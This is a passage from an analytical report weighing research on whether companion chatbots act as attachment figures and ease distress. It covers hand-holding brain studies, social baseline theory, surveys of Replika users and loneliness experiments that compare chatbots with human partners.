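A further limit is who takes part. Of the 666 couples who showed interest in the brain study, only 62 passed the telephone screening. The researchers excluded anyone with a history of physical or sexual abuse, couples with any violence in the relationship, and people who drank heavily or were already in therapy. Some of these exclusions were for ethical or practical reasons. But the study then says little about people who have learned to fear those close to them, who might have the strongest reasons to prefer a chatbot. (Other studies have applied the therapy to survivors of childhood abuse.)

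Even a high success rate wouldn't establish Johnson's premise, because couples might get better by no longer attacking each other and feel more secure only as a result. The hand-holding experiments test the premise more directly because they isolate one thing a partner does.

### Social baseline theory

Holding a partner's hand could calm someone by strengthening their self-control, or by making the threat seem smaller so that there is less to control. *Toward a radically embodied neuroscience of attachment and relationships* (2015) explains that standard models predict the first, so brain areas that regulate emotion should become more active when a partner is there. In the hand-holding experiments, those areas became less active.

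Coan and his colleague Lane Beckes built a general theory on this result, called social baseline theory. Gross and Medina-DeVilliers (2020), in *Cognitive Processes Unfold in a Social Context*, explain it by analogy with body temperature. The body uses energy to stay near a set point when its temperature drifts. According to the theory, the human brain's set point includes other people, so company is the normal condition rather than an extra aid to coping, and being alone takes extra energy.

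The theory distinguishes two ways other people save us effort, which *Loneliness, Social Integration and Consumption of Sugar-Containing Beverages* (2014) defines as risk distribution and load sharing. In risk distribution, each member of a group can be less watchful because the group has more eyes and ears than one person. Load sharing saves further effort through trust between people who are close and depend on each other. Someone waiting at a deserted station can be less watchful if any harmless stranger is on the platform, but only a friend would also notice that she looked ill and take her home.

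Supporters of the theory also cite evidence other than brain scans. Gross and Medina-DeVilliers report that Chilean rats huddling in threes or fives in the cold cut their metabolic rate by almost half. People who imagined someone supportive judged a hill to be less steep than people who imagined someone negative. In a correlational study, isolated people drank more sugary drinks, as if they were stocking up on energy. This evidence is suggestive, but rats keep each other warm whether or not they trust each other, and isolated people might drink more sugary drinks for many other reasons.

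A bigger worry is that the theory is hard to refute. It can explain why a stranger's hand helped in 2006 (risk distribution) and why it didn't in 2017 (nobody expects much from a stranger). Gross and Medina-DeVilliers add that each person has a different baseline, depending on early experience. This is probably true, but unless researchers measure the baseline beforehand, they can fit it to almost any result. *Social baseline theory* (2022), a review by Beckes and David Sbarra, who had both helped to develop the theory, concludes that support for it continues to grow.

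The central observation is more secure than the theory. Distraction alone probably doesn't explain it, because a stranger's hand would then have worked about as well as a familiar person's in the larger experiment, and it didn't. Something about a familiar person seems to reduce the brain's response to a threat, apparently without making the threatened person try harder to control their emotions.

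On this theory, relying on someone is also risky. Gross and Medina-DeVilliers note that a person who relaxes because they trust a companion to keep watch is in more danger if the companion doesn't. Feeling safe with someone is useful to the extent that that person actually shares the load.

### The dependency paradox

Effective dependency should also leave a person more able to act alone. In a 2007 paper, the psychologist Brooke Feeney called this the dependency paradox, because people become more independent when their partners accept their dependence. She collected reports from couples, observed them in the laboratory and followed them for six months. People whose partners accepted their need for help later did more to pursue goals on their own. Johnson cites her work as evidence that security gives people confidence and competence in their careers.

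This finding bears closely on the secure base question, and it counts against Schnarch's fear that support makes people weaker. But in the follow-up, Feeney couldn't assign people to accepting or unaccepting partners, so people's independence could have affected how accepting their partners were. It may be easier to accept the occasional bad day of someone who is already capable and likely to do well. A husband whose wife has needed rescuing every week for years might become less accepting because she is less independent.

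In the therapy study, several brain areas involved in self-control were unexpectedly more active after therapy than before when the women faced the shock alone. Johnson and colleagues considered whether dependence had made it harder for the women to be alone. If it had, the women should have felt worse alone, but they reported less agitation than before and no change in positive feelings. The researchers therefore suggest that therapy had made the women better at regulating themselves, or more motivated to do it. They proposed this after seeing the results, and without a control group it is little more than a guess. Still, the results are at least a sign that the women had not become helpless without a hand to hold.

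### How primary is "primary"?

Johnson's word "primary" could mean that connection is the earliest way people regulate emotion, the usual way, or the most powerful way. The first meaning is the easiest to defend, because a frightened baby can't talk itself out of its fear and needs somebody to pick it up. Social baseline theory claims roughly the second, and the evidence for it is promising but incomplete.

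Testing the third meaning requires a comparison that none of the hand-holding experiments made. The obvious alternative to compare with a partner's hand is reappraisal, which means thinking about a situation differently so that it is less upsetting. Helen might tell herself that her manager was under pressure and that the customers have already forgotten. Cognitive therapists teach this, though many people do it untaught. To find out whether a partner's hand works better, researchers would have to ask some people to reappraise the threat of shock and have others hold their partner's hand. In the 2017 study, the difference between holding a partner's hand and holding no hand was 0.3 points, which doesn't suggest that hand-holding would easily outperform reappraisal.

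Johnson has a good reply. She and her colleagues point out that reappraisal is a form of deliberate self-control, which the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex supports, and that using this region takes effort. A badly frightened person may have little effort to spare. If a partner's presence already makes the threat seem smaller, that person doesn't need to make the effort. But reappraisal still works when the partner is unavailable or is causing the distress.

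The two methods also overlap. If Helen rang her sister, the sister might well help her reappraise what happened by saying that everyone makes mistakes and that the manager was out of line. A person who calms herself by remembering what her father used to say is using an attachment figure to regulate her own emotions.

So the evidence supports Johnson if she means that connection is one of the basic ways adults steady themselves. She wrote "a primary" device, which allows for others. In her 2019 chapter she went further and called co-regulation and connection "our most basic survive-and-thrive strategy", which nobody has shown for adults.

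### What could text supply?

These studies combined several ingredients, and a chatbot that communicates in writing could offer only some of them.

| Ingredient | Where it appears | Could text supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | All three hand-holding experiments | No |
| Bodily presence | The same experiments; the comparison of romantic partners with friends | No |
| Shared history | The difference between a familiar hand and a stranger's | Partly, if the exchanges continue over time |
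| Expected support | The link between perceived support and the effect of a partner's hand | Yes, if the person believes it |
| A remembered figure | Studies using pictures or reminders of loved ones | Yes, by bringing the figure to mind |

Of the ways a trusted person might calm an adult, touch has the most direct evidence, but neither Helen's text-based app nor her sister on the phone can provide it. The hand-holding experiments therefore don't show that a call works. If a call from her sister does calm Helen better than the app, the reason must be something other than touch, perhaps their history or what Helen expects her sister to do for her.

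There is some evidence that people can draw comfort from someone who isn't there. Coan and colleagues cite studies in which pictures of loved ones, or reminders of an attachment figure, had effects similar to those of holding a hand. Mikulincer and Shaver (2023), in *An Overview of Attachment Theory and Research*, write that real or imagined contact with caring figures, including people who have died and spiritual figures, makes people more secure. Much of this research used White European and North American samples, so the findings may not be universal. A few written words could easily remind someone of a loved one. But if a chatbot's message reminded Helen of her sister, the comfort would come from her bond with her sister.

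Researchers have also scanned people's brains while they received supportive messages. Clark-Polner and Clark (2014), in *Understanding and accounting for relational context is critical for social neuroscience*, describe a study in which two players stopped throwing the ball to a participant in a computer game. The participant then received supportive text messages from a stranger. Clark-Polner and Clark doubt that such experiments tell us how people respond to support from someone they know well. A study of strangers may be a fair guide to a user's first evening with a chatbot, but less so after a year of nightly conversations, when the user may no longer think of it as a stranger.

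## Do users become attached to companion chatbots?

After a year of nightly conversations, Helen may know a chatbot very well without being attached to it. Most people have colleagues and neighbours they know fairly well but would never turn to when frightened. Researchers disagree about whether users of companion chatbots become attached to them. De Freitas argues that they do, and that chatbots provoke attachment unusually strongly. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed the research for the journal Addictive Behaviors Reports in 2026 and concluded that it doesn't yet show attachment in the strict sense.

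### De Freitas's case

De Freitas matches published findings to each of the four markers of attachment. For proximity maintenance, he cites interviews that Xie and Pentina conducted with 14 users of the companion app Replika. The users talked to it daily, for minutes to hours, in spare moments and when they wanted support. Some kept it open while they worked, and others made it part of their lunch or bedtime routine.

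He also cites a study in which he and his colleagues asked Replika users how close they felt to their companion and to various people in their lives. The users felt closer to their Replika than to anyone except a close family member. In a similar study, ChatGPT users felt less close to ChatGPT than to any of the people in their lives.

To study separation distress, the same researchers asked Replika users to imagine losing their companion. Users expected to mourn it more than any other technology on the list, including favourite apps, voice assistants and cars. They expected to mourn only a pet more. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed than if they lost the other technologies, so they seem to have had something like grief in mind rather than inconvenience. As evidence of a safe haven, De Freitas cites experiments in which chatting to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness.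 His evidence of a secure base includes a six-week trial in which students who used a wellness chatbot came to feel more connected to their university.

People can report a strong bond with a chatbot without mistaking it for a person. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 people who used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Participants described deep attachments while denying that chatbots had "real" human qualities such as sentience. The researchers recruited partly through online groups for fans of each product, so these users may be unusually devoted.

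De Freitas's four markers mostly come from different people, so they don't show that any one person was attached to a chatbot. Xie and Pentina's interviewees kept the app close, other Replika users predicted that they would grieve, and the students with the wellness chatbot felt more connected to their university. Some research comes closer to finding the markers in the same people. Shu, Lai and He (2026), in *Human-AI attachment*, cite work in which Replika users stayed close to the app, used it as both a safe haven and a secure base, and regarded it as a supplement to their other attachment figures.

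### Are chatbots "hyper attachment" objects?

De Freitas makes the bolder claim that AI companions are "hyper attachment objects", which provoke especially strong attachment behaviour. He lists seven features that he thinks intensify attachment or caregiving: responding to us, seeming to empathize, being available on demand, seeming to have an inner life, validating our feelings, not judging us, and appealing for our care. In his comparison, only AI companions have all seven. Other people aren't always available or free of judgment, and pets don't seem to empathize with us or validate our feelings. He credits celebrities only with seeming to have an inner life, and objects only with being available.

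This list helps explain why someone might become strongly attached to a chatbot, but it isn't evidence that anyone has. It also fits one of his own findings poorly. If every feature on it strengthened attachment, Replika users should expect to mourn their companion more than a pet, but they expect to mourn it less. Perhaps the features a chatbot lacks matter more than the ones on the list. A dog, for example, has a body and will die some day whatever its owner does.

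The closeness ratings support him better, since users rated Replika as closer than their close friends. But people can come to feel close very quickly. The online publication Silicon Canals describes two experiments in which 492 university students spent 15 minutes answering increasingly personal questions. The students believed they were exchanging answers with a person or an AI, but the researchers had prepared all the replies in advance. On the more personal questions, students who thought their partner was human felt closer after replies from a language model than after replies from real people. Few people form an attachment in 15 minutes, so feeling close to a chatbot isn't enough to show attachment.

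### The review of 12 studies

Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that Impram, Szabo and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion. They searched for research from 2010 to 2025 and selected 12 original studies, ten of them peer-reviewed. They separated physical robots from software, and distinguished the technologies behind each system, because a robot dog may affect people differently from an app. They then checked what each study had measured against strict definitions of attachment and addiction.

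They accept that people form personally meaningful connections with these chatbots. But in their judgment, none of the 12 studies shows that such a connection is a true attachment, or that heavy use is a distinct behavioural addiction. They think people's involvement varies widely and doesn't follow a single path from warm feelings to a disorder.

One of the 12 was a survey of students who used Replika. Of these students, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. These figures suggest that Replika comforted lonely students, but they don't show whether the students went to it first when something frightened them, or whether another pleasant chatbot would have comforted them just as much.

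The two sides also draw on some of the same evidence. Vivian Ta and colleagues analysed 1,854 public reviews of Replika and open-ended answers from 66 users, who described companionship and a safe space to talk without fear of judgment. De Freitas cites this study among his evidence for a safe haven, while Impram and Szabo's group counts it among the 12 that fall short. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much a report of comfort can prove, rather than about what users say.

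The review also has weaknesses. The record-level logs of the original database search did not survive, and the researchers had to verify every source in a second phase. They dropped two sources and added the study by Ta and colleagues, which they had overlooked. They describe the set as non-exhaustive, and nobody can now check exactly how they first chose it. More importantly, they showed only that existing studies haven't established attachment. If nobody has run the right test, the lack of a positive result is very weak evidence that users aren't attached.

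Their complaint about loose definitions is still fair, and other researchers have made a similar one about work on robots. In *Exploring Emotional Connections*, Mitchell and Jeon reviewed research on attachment to robots. Dolan reports that, across 30 studies, researchers rarely based their claims about emotional bonds on established theories of attachment.

### What the questionnaires measure

Much of the evidence comes from questionnaires, which researchers have often adapted from work on other subjects. In two pilot studies and one main study, published in May 2025, Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio, psychologists at Waseda University in Japan, drew on research about human relationships to develop the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale. It applies the two familiar dimensions, attachment anxiety and attachment avoidance, to AI. An anxious user, for example, fears that the AI will respond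 inadequately.

Waseda University's press release *Attachment Theory* (2025) reports that nearly 75% of participants turned to AI for advice, and about 39% saw it as a constant, dependable presence. Seeking advice is weak evidence of attachment, because people also get advice from search engines. The second figure is better evidence, though people can consider a service constant and dependable without being attached to it.

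A deeper problem is that the two dimensions describe how people handle a bond, so they are hard to interpret when we don't know whether a bond exists. Suppose Helen's manager uses ChatGPT only for stock lists and would find it absurd to confide in it. He might well score high in avoidance. When a husband is uncomfortable with closeness to his wife, attachment researchers suspect that he is suppressing a need for her, but the manager probably has no such need. Similarly, a user might fear an inadequate response simply because chatbots make mistakes. Waseda University states that the findings don't mean people are forming genuine emotional attachments to AI. They suggest only that theories about human relationships may apply to AI as well.

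For a much larger study, published in the journal Technology in Society in 2026, researchers surveyed 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States. Silicon Canals reports that at least a third described one or more behaviours that the researchers related to attachment. Some people missed their chatbot after time away, which resembles separation distress. Others used polite social language with it, which is weaker evidence of attachment because people are also polite to strangers.

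The most striking result is that 20.94% named a chatbot as their first choice for sharing secrets. This at least involves a preference for the chatbot over other people, which attachment would lead us to expect. But there is a simpler explanation for it. In a summary from the study's funder, 68% of respondents felt a sense of privacy with chatbots, and a secret may seem safest with a listener who doesn't know any of one's friends. (Whether it is really safe with a company's servers is another matter.)

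The survey also found that people with larger social networks were more attached to chatbots, which the researchers had not expected. De Freitas notes that people are more likely to form unusual attachments when those close to them don't reliably provide security, which might suggest that isolated people would be the most attached. The survey is evidence against that inference, but it is not decisive, because someone with many friends may still have nobody to turn to when they need support. The researchers also questioned people only once, so they can't tell whether support from a chatbot produces attachment or attached people notice more support.

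Self-reports may also miss some bonds. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study of students in which 92.9% showed companionship-style behaviour in their chat logs, but only 11.8% acknowledged using AI for companionship. Either most of these students didn't recognize what they were doing, or the researchers defined companionship broadly. Shu and colleagues mention people who scored low on scales of attachment to consumer products but still longed for their robots, so these scales can miss bonds too.

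Studies that use scales of "AI dependence" could classify a contented user who is fond of a chatbot as addicted. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that some researchers adapted these scales from ones for smartphone or social media addiction, while others wrote their own. Some of the new scales measure strong emotional attachment without including any sign of dependence. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and often found a gap between what researchers said they were studying and what they measured. Almost all of these studies were surveys, and only one used an observation rubric.

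### Habits, parasocial ties and attachments

Several kinds of tie could lead someone to open an app every night, so it helps to separate them. The definitions below follow Dolan's account of the review, except for habit, which this report adds.

| Tie | What defines it | How it might look in Helen's case |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Repetition in the same circumstances | She opens the app on the bus because she always does |
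| Companionship | Friendly company | She enjoys joking with it about her day |
| Parasocial tie | One-sided feelings for a media persona | She feels she knows a character who doesn't know her |
| Problematic use | Loss of control, neglect of other priorities, or continuing despite real harm | She keeps arriving late for work because she can't stop chatting |
| Attachment | Closeness, a safe haven, a secure base and separation distress | After a mistake at work she wants this chatbot in particular, and she longs for it when it is gone |

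These ties can overlap. Helen might begin with a habit and gradually become attached, or be attached and also unable to stop. But none of the first four ties is enough to show attachment. The daily routines that Xie and Pentina recorded, for instance, fit the first row about as well as the last, since people also check the news over lunch and before bed.

Even strong emotion after a loss is ambiguous. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, many users reacted with grief and anger. De Freitas interprets such reactions as separation distress, while *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes them as "withdrawal-like" and suggestive of a behavioural addiction. It is hard to tell which interpretation is right from posts written in the first days of a loss, because a bereaved person and someone who has just given up smoking may both be miserable and unable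 to think about anything else.

Parasocial ties are harder to classify, because researchers disagree about definitions. In the standard example, a viewer feels close to a television personality who never answers. Because a chatbot does answer, Shu and colleagues classify attachment to AI as a special type of parasocial attachment, with direct interaction but no reciprocity. De Freitas calls AI companions reciprocal, but the two views don't really contradict each other. He means that the chatbot responds to what the user does, while Shu and colleagues mean that the support goes only one way. Impram and Szabo's group separates parasocial ties from attachment. All three could agree on the facts about Helen and still disagree about whether she is attached.

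The strict definition is better for applying Johnson's theory, because her claims about calm and confidence concern people's attachment figures. We can't assume that those claims also apply to a favourite newsreader.

The comparison researchers choose also affects what they ask about attachment. Shu and colleagues explain that researchers who compare AI to an object ask how far it has become part of a person's self-concept, while those who compare it to a pet ask how far it replaces human company and what social status it has. Only those who compare it to a person ask whether someone uses it as a safe haven and a secure base. In one study of nursing homes, residents' overall attachment to the robot dog Aibo did not differ significantly from their attachment to a living dog, but this doesn't imply that Aibo could do what a husband or sister does.

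### What would a strict test look like?

According to Shu and colleagues, some researchers propose that someone has a robust attachment to AI if they seek it out when upset, are significantly distressed when separated from it, and consistently find safety or comfort in it. To test for such attachment properly, researchers would have to observe people's behaviour as well as ask about it.

The hand-holding experiments suggest a way to test for attachment. Researchers could recruit people who had used the same companion for a year or two. They would tell half the participants that they were about to give a speech to an unfriendly panel, and the other half that they were about to watch a film about gardening. Everyone would then wait ten minutes with a phone. They could use it to contact their own companion, a new chatbot that ran on the same model but had no memory of them, or a close friend,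 or to play a game.

If users are attached, the threat of the speech should make them more likely to choose their own companion over the alternatives. If they only have a habit, they should open it about as often before the film as before the speech. The new chatbot corresponds to the stranger's hand. If it calms people just as well as their own companion, they value a service that any similar system could provide. For Johnson, an attachment figure must be special and irreplaceable, but Shu and colleagues suspect that people bond with AI as an abstract system rather than as a particular individual. Comparing the two chatbots would test that suspicion.

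A second stage could block the companion for a few days, along with another app that the person used equally often. If people longed for the companion but were only irritated about the other app, the longing would be hard to explain as habit. Researchers would have to leave out anyone who relied on the companion in a crisis, so they might miss the most attached users. A third stage would test whether the companion acts as a secure base by seeing whether people took on harder tasks when they knew they could reach it afterwards.

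It seems reasonable to ask for more direct evidence of attachment to chatbots than of attachment between people. Psychologists have watched infants with their caregivers for decades, and there is a plausible evolutionary reason for adults to form such bonds with each other, but neither of these is a reason to expect attachment to a chatbot. Still, the fact that no study has established attachment to chatbots is weaker evidence against it than it sounds. De Freitas could fairly object that hardly any marriage has passed such a test either. Hazan and Shaver began the study of adult attachment with short self-descriptions in a questionnaire, and couple therapists treat a husband as attached to his wife without first testing how he behaves when frightened. Fraley and Shaver, however, already thought researchers were too quick to assume that romantic partners were attached.

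Some users are probably attached to their chatbots. Familiarity alone wouldn't lead people to expect grief, and habit wouldn't explain why they feel closer to a chatbot than to their friends. But De Freitas's sources don't fully support his claim that users display all four markers. The number of attached users is unknown, and survey figures vary widely and don't help much because the surveys count such different things.

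### Attached but insecure

If Helen passed every stage of the test, we would know where she turns for safety, but not whether she can count on finding it there. Andrew, for example, was attached to Sarah throughout the years when he panicked and she withdrew. He wanted comfort from her in particular, and her distance frightened him because she mattered so much.

De Freitas accepts this distinction and notes that inconsistent support can make people seek reassurance more intensely. So we can't judge whether an attachment is a good one by the strength of the attachment behaviour, which is what "hyper" refers to. Someone who opens the app forty times a day may be like the woman who keeps ringing her sister because no call settles her fear.

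## Does a chatbot's comfort relieve distress?

A call to her sister settles the woman's fear if she is calmer afterwards than she would have been without calling. To test whether a chatbot relieves distress in this sense, researchers need people who feel bad, a measure of how they feel before and after a chat, and a comparison group that spends the time on something else. Several experiments come close, but they usually measure loneliness, which isn't quite the distress Johnson had in mind. Helen, for example, was shaken after her manager corrected her, but she may not have been lonely.

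### Fifteen minutes of conversation

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) report the best-known experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one, people rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after a 15-minute activity. One group chatted with an AI companion that the researchers had built on GPT-3, an early language model. A second group chatted with the same companion but believed it was a person, and a third chatted with another participant. The rest watched YouTube or did nothing.

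| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with the AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with the companion, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

All three kinds of chat reduced loneliness significantly. Watching YouTube didn't, and people who did nothing became lonelier. The companion's effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but people ended up less lonely than they had predicted. More than half of the 601 recruits failed a check on whether they understood the questions, though the results held when the researchers included them.

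De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the companion worked about as well as a person. But with only about fifty people in each of those two groups, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. By contrast, *Physiologically Stressful, Socially Connecting* (Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues, 2026), a randomized study of 297 people, found that talking to a human reduced loneliness more than talking to a chatbot did. We can infer little from either study about how an app would compare with Helen's sister. De Freitas and colleagues' human partners, for example, were strangers who had signed up for the same paid task.

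In another of their experiments, participants chatted for 15 minutes a day for a week with a newer version of the companion, which could remember earlier conversations. Their loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day and about the same size on each day after that.

The relief didn't build up, however. Before their daily chats, these people were on average no less lonely than a control group that only filled in a short questionnaire each day. Loneliness fell over the week in both groups, perhaps because the daily check-ins themselves felt caring. De Freitas has since described the relief as "acute rather than durable". He and his colleagues had written in the working paper's abstract that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness" over a week. In the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), they changed this to the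 more accurate "consistently provides momentary reductions in loneliness after use".

### Feeling heard

To find out why the companion helped, De Freitas and colleagues compared three chatbots that ran on GPT-4 with different instructions. The first was the caring companion. The second was an assistant that would discuss any topic but offered no emotional response, and the third could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, but didn't fall with the third chatbot.

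Participants also rated how much they felt heard, meaning that the chatbot seemed to understand them and to listen with attention, empathy and respect. The companion averaged 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. Feeling heard explained more of the difference in relief than the chatbot's conversational competence did.

We can be fairly confident that the warm instructions caused the extra relief, because the researchers assigned people to the chatbots at random. We can be less sure that feeling heard was the reason. People rated how heard they felt and how lonely they were at the same time, after the chat, so being cheered up might have led them to rate the chatbot as more understanding.

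Two simpler explanations are that people felt better because they had said what was bothering them, or because the chat had distracted them. The journal version reports that neither explanation is enough on its own. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a business school's summary of a talk by De Freitas, the chatbot reduced loneliness more than journaling did. De Freitas concluded that people need someone or something to respond to what they disclose.

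Feeling heard is close to feeling that someone is responsive in Johnson's sense. The scale included an item on whether the chatbot "put itself in my shoes". On reflection, many users might deny that software can do that, but the impression that it did could still comfort them.

### Two weeks with a chatbot or a fellow student

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia got a less encouraging result. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know. Others texted Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to act like an ideal friend by listening, validating feelings and checking in. The rest wrote one sentence about what they had done that day.

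404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted another student and by around 2% in each of the other groups. So two weeks of sympathetic conversation with Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing a sentence a day.

Sam did comfort students in the short run, since they reported less negative mood after chatting with it than after writing in their journals. In *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li told Hepburn that it was like a "digital painkiller", which eases a symptom for a while.

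The two sets of experiments are compatible because they measured loneliness at different times. De Freitas and colleagues asked people within minutes of a chat how lonely they felt, while Li and colleagues asked before the study began and again on day 15. The first method will detect a drop in loneliness that lasts only an hour or two, but the second will probably miss it.

The human partners also had different opportunities to become friends. De Freitas and colleagues gave two strangers 15 minutes together, which is hardly enough. Li's students had two weeks and attended the same university, and about a third of those who texted a peer exchanged contact details. When the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week, 33% of the human pairs kept talking, compared with 14% of the students who had been texting Sam.

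Li suspects that the chatbot failed because it gave students no chance to support anyone else. Her team had a GPT model rate about 2,000 daily conversations for empathy. Sam scored higher than the human partners, but students scored lower with Sam than with each other. This fits her explanation but doesn't test it. The experiment can't separate the benefit of giving support from the other advantages of talking to a fellow student, who may be homesick in the same week or invite someone to a game night.

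### Objections to the student experiment

One of De Freitas's two objections to Li's experiment is that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. If it didn't, it was a poor stand-in for a commercial companion. But Li told Hepburn that the chatbot, Sam, had a built-in memory and could bring up details such as a barbecue that a student had mentioned three days before. That seems to answer the objection, unless the memory worked badly in practice.

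The other, more serious objection is that the human pairs had met. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, confirms that they saw each other briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. Even a short meeting might make someone's later messages feel warmer, so we can't conclude that texts from an unseen stranger would have worked as well. But the meeting can't explain why Sam did no better than a one-sentence journal, since the students who wrote journals had no partner to meet.

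Petrova also notes that most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, so a chatbot might do more for people who are. De Freitas reported in his talk that lonelier people gained more from his companion chatbot. But very lonely people tend to score closer to average when measured again, even without a chatbot, so this is only weak support.

Another limitation is that Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model far less capable than current ones. A better model might be a better companion. But Sam already showed more empathy than the students' human partners, so if Sam lacked something, more skilful sympathy might not have fixed that.

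Longer studies have had conflicting results. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes an experiment with 12,365 French adults in which four weeks of personal chats left people lonelier than a control group. But PsyPost reports that people who used Replika were less lonely than a control group after one, three and five months.

### Does it matter that the sympathy comes from an AI?

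Other researchers have found that AI can write more empathic messages than people do. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had 641 people rate advice to a friend facing a break-up. People wrote half of the advice and GPT-4 wrote the other half. On a five-point scale, GPT-4's advice scored higher for quality (4.0 against 3.6), for recognizing the friend's feelings (4.1 against 3.6) and for seeming to want to help (4.2 against 3.9). It did not score higher for seeming to share the friend's feelings.

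Whether readers were told that a person or an AI had written the advice made little difference to their ratings. They rated the quality of the AI's advice 4.1 when they thought a person had written it and 3.9 when they thought an AI had. A second experiment with 500 people produced similar results.

But the source mattered more in a 2025 study by Rubin and colleagues, which Festor and colleagues summarize. Participants who shared an emotional experience of their own considered the reply less empathic if they believed an AI had written it, apparently because they thought it didn't share their feelings or care about them. When they could have an AI's reply at once or wait for a human's, they were willing to wait significantly longer for the human's. Similarly, *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) cites work by Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht in which people rated AI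 empathy more highly but chose to receive human empathy.

These studies may disagree because the readers were in different positions. Festor's participants judged advice meant for somebody else, so they could concentrate on whether it was good, while Rubin's had just described their own troubles. When we are upset, we often want someone to care as well as to say the right thing. A friend's kind message is evidence that the friend cares, but the same message from a chatbot may show only that it can write kind messages.

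People could still find comfort in a reply they value less. In *Emotional Support through AI* (Hu, 2026), 279 people vented about their problems and received AI-written replies, which some believed came with a human's help. Stress and loneliness fell by similar amounts whether or not they believed this. Everyone vented, so some of the relief may have come from putting the problem into words. Still, the experiment gives no sign that people have to believe a human is listening to feel better.

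The 15-minute experiment is less clear on this point. Loneliness fell by 9.9 points among people who mistook the companion for a person and by 6.8 among those who knew it was an AI. But the researchers had to leave out the 63% who saw through the deception, and the people who remained were lonelier to begin with.

Users of companion chatbots normally know they are talking to a chatbot. Helen might value her sister's sympathy far more than the app's and still calm down just as quickly with the app.

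### What happens in the body?

All of this evidence is self-reported, and people may say that a chat calmed them when they merely enjoyed it. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, argue that bodily measures are a harder test. A machine that remembers a user's name and history can easily lead the user to report feeling connected to it, but it is much harder for it to cause a bodily change in the user that depends on that machine in particular.

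One such change, seen in people and many animals, is social buffering. When a bonded partner is present, a stressful event raises the hormone cortisol less, and the body recovers faster. A few studies have taken similar measurements with chatbots or similar technology, but none properly tests whether a chatbot can provide social buffering.

Proctor and colleagues measured heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to fall when people are under stress. It fell during conversations with both humans and chatbots. They interpret this as a sign that conversation strains the body in the short term. They don't mention a stressor in their abstract, so we can learn little from this result about whether a chatbot can calm someone who is already frightened.

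Mayer, Swysen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations*, put 163 healthy volunteers through a stressful mock consultation in which a doctor delivered bad news. The volunteers reported less stress when they thought the doctor was an AI than when they knew it was human (52 against 64 out of 100). Salivary cortisol did not clearly differ between the chatbot and a human doctor in the room. The "AI" was really a hidden person, who delivered the bad news and did not comfort anyone afterwards. People who found the situation more credible also had stronger stress responses, so the supposed AI may have caused less stress because they took it less seriously.

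The review *Physiological Responses to Virtual Reality‐Based Stress Regulation and Relaxation Interventions* summarizes an older kind of experiment that comes closest to testing comfort. Kothgassner and colleagues put 56 students through a stressful task. Beforehand, some received support from a real person, some from a virtual figure with scripted answers, and some from no one. After the task, students who had the virtual figure or no support had faster heart rates than those who had the real person. This seems to count against artificial comfort, but the room itself may have made a difference, since the real person was in a real waiting room and the other students were in a virtual one. Modern chatbots are also much more responsive than a script.

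Research on robots has a similar gap. Khan and Blagrove describe a care home where residents' stress hormones improved in the month after two robot seals arrived, but there was no control group. A later trial compared the same robot with its robotic features switched on and off, but measured behaviour and quality of life instead of hormones.

The hand-holding studies, which scanned people's brains under threat, are the most direct evidence for Johnson's view of co-regulation, but there seems to be no published equivalent in which a chatbot provides the support. This gap in the research doesn't count against chatbots. Khan and Blagrove see no theoretical reason to expect bodily regulation to be different in kind with an artificial partner. Researchers could start by repeating Kothgassner's experiment in one ordinary room, replacing the scripted figure with students' own chatbots and taking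 saliva samples as well as heart rates.

### Momentary relief and a safe haven

A person who feels better at the end of a chat may have regained her emotional balance, as Johnson expects of a safe haven, or her distress may only have paused and may return soon after the chat ends.

Chatbots could still be a safe haven even though the relief they give doesn't accumulate. We don't expect a husband's hug on Monday to prevent a fright on Thursday. Li's finding about loneliness also doesn't show that Sam failed to comfort anyone, because a student could recover well from every bad day by talking to Sam and still have no friends after two weeks.

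But Johnson expects dependable comfort to have a lasting effect, so the woman who keeps ringing her sister should eventually need fewer calls. If an app brought the same relief every night but its user was just as frightened the next day, it would be doing only part of what a safe haven does.

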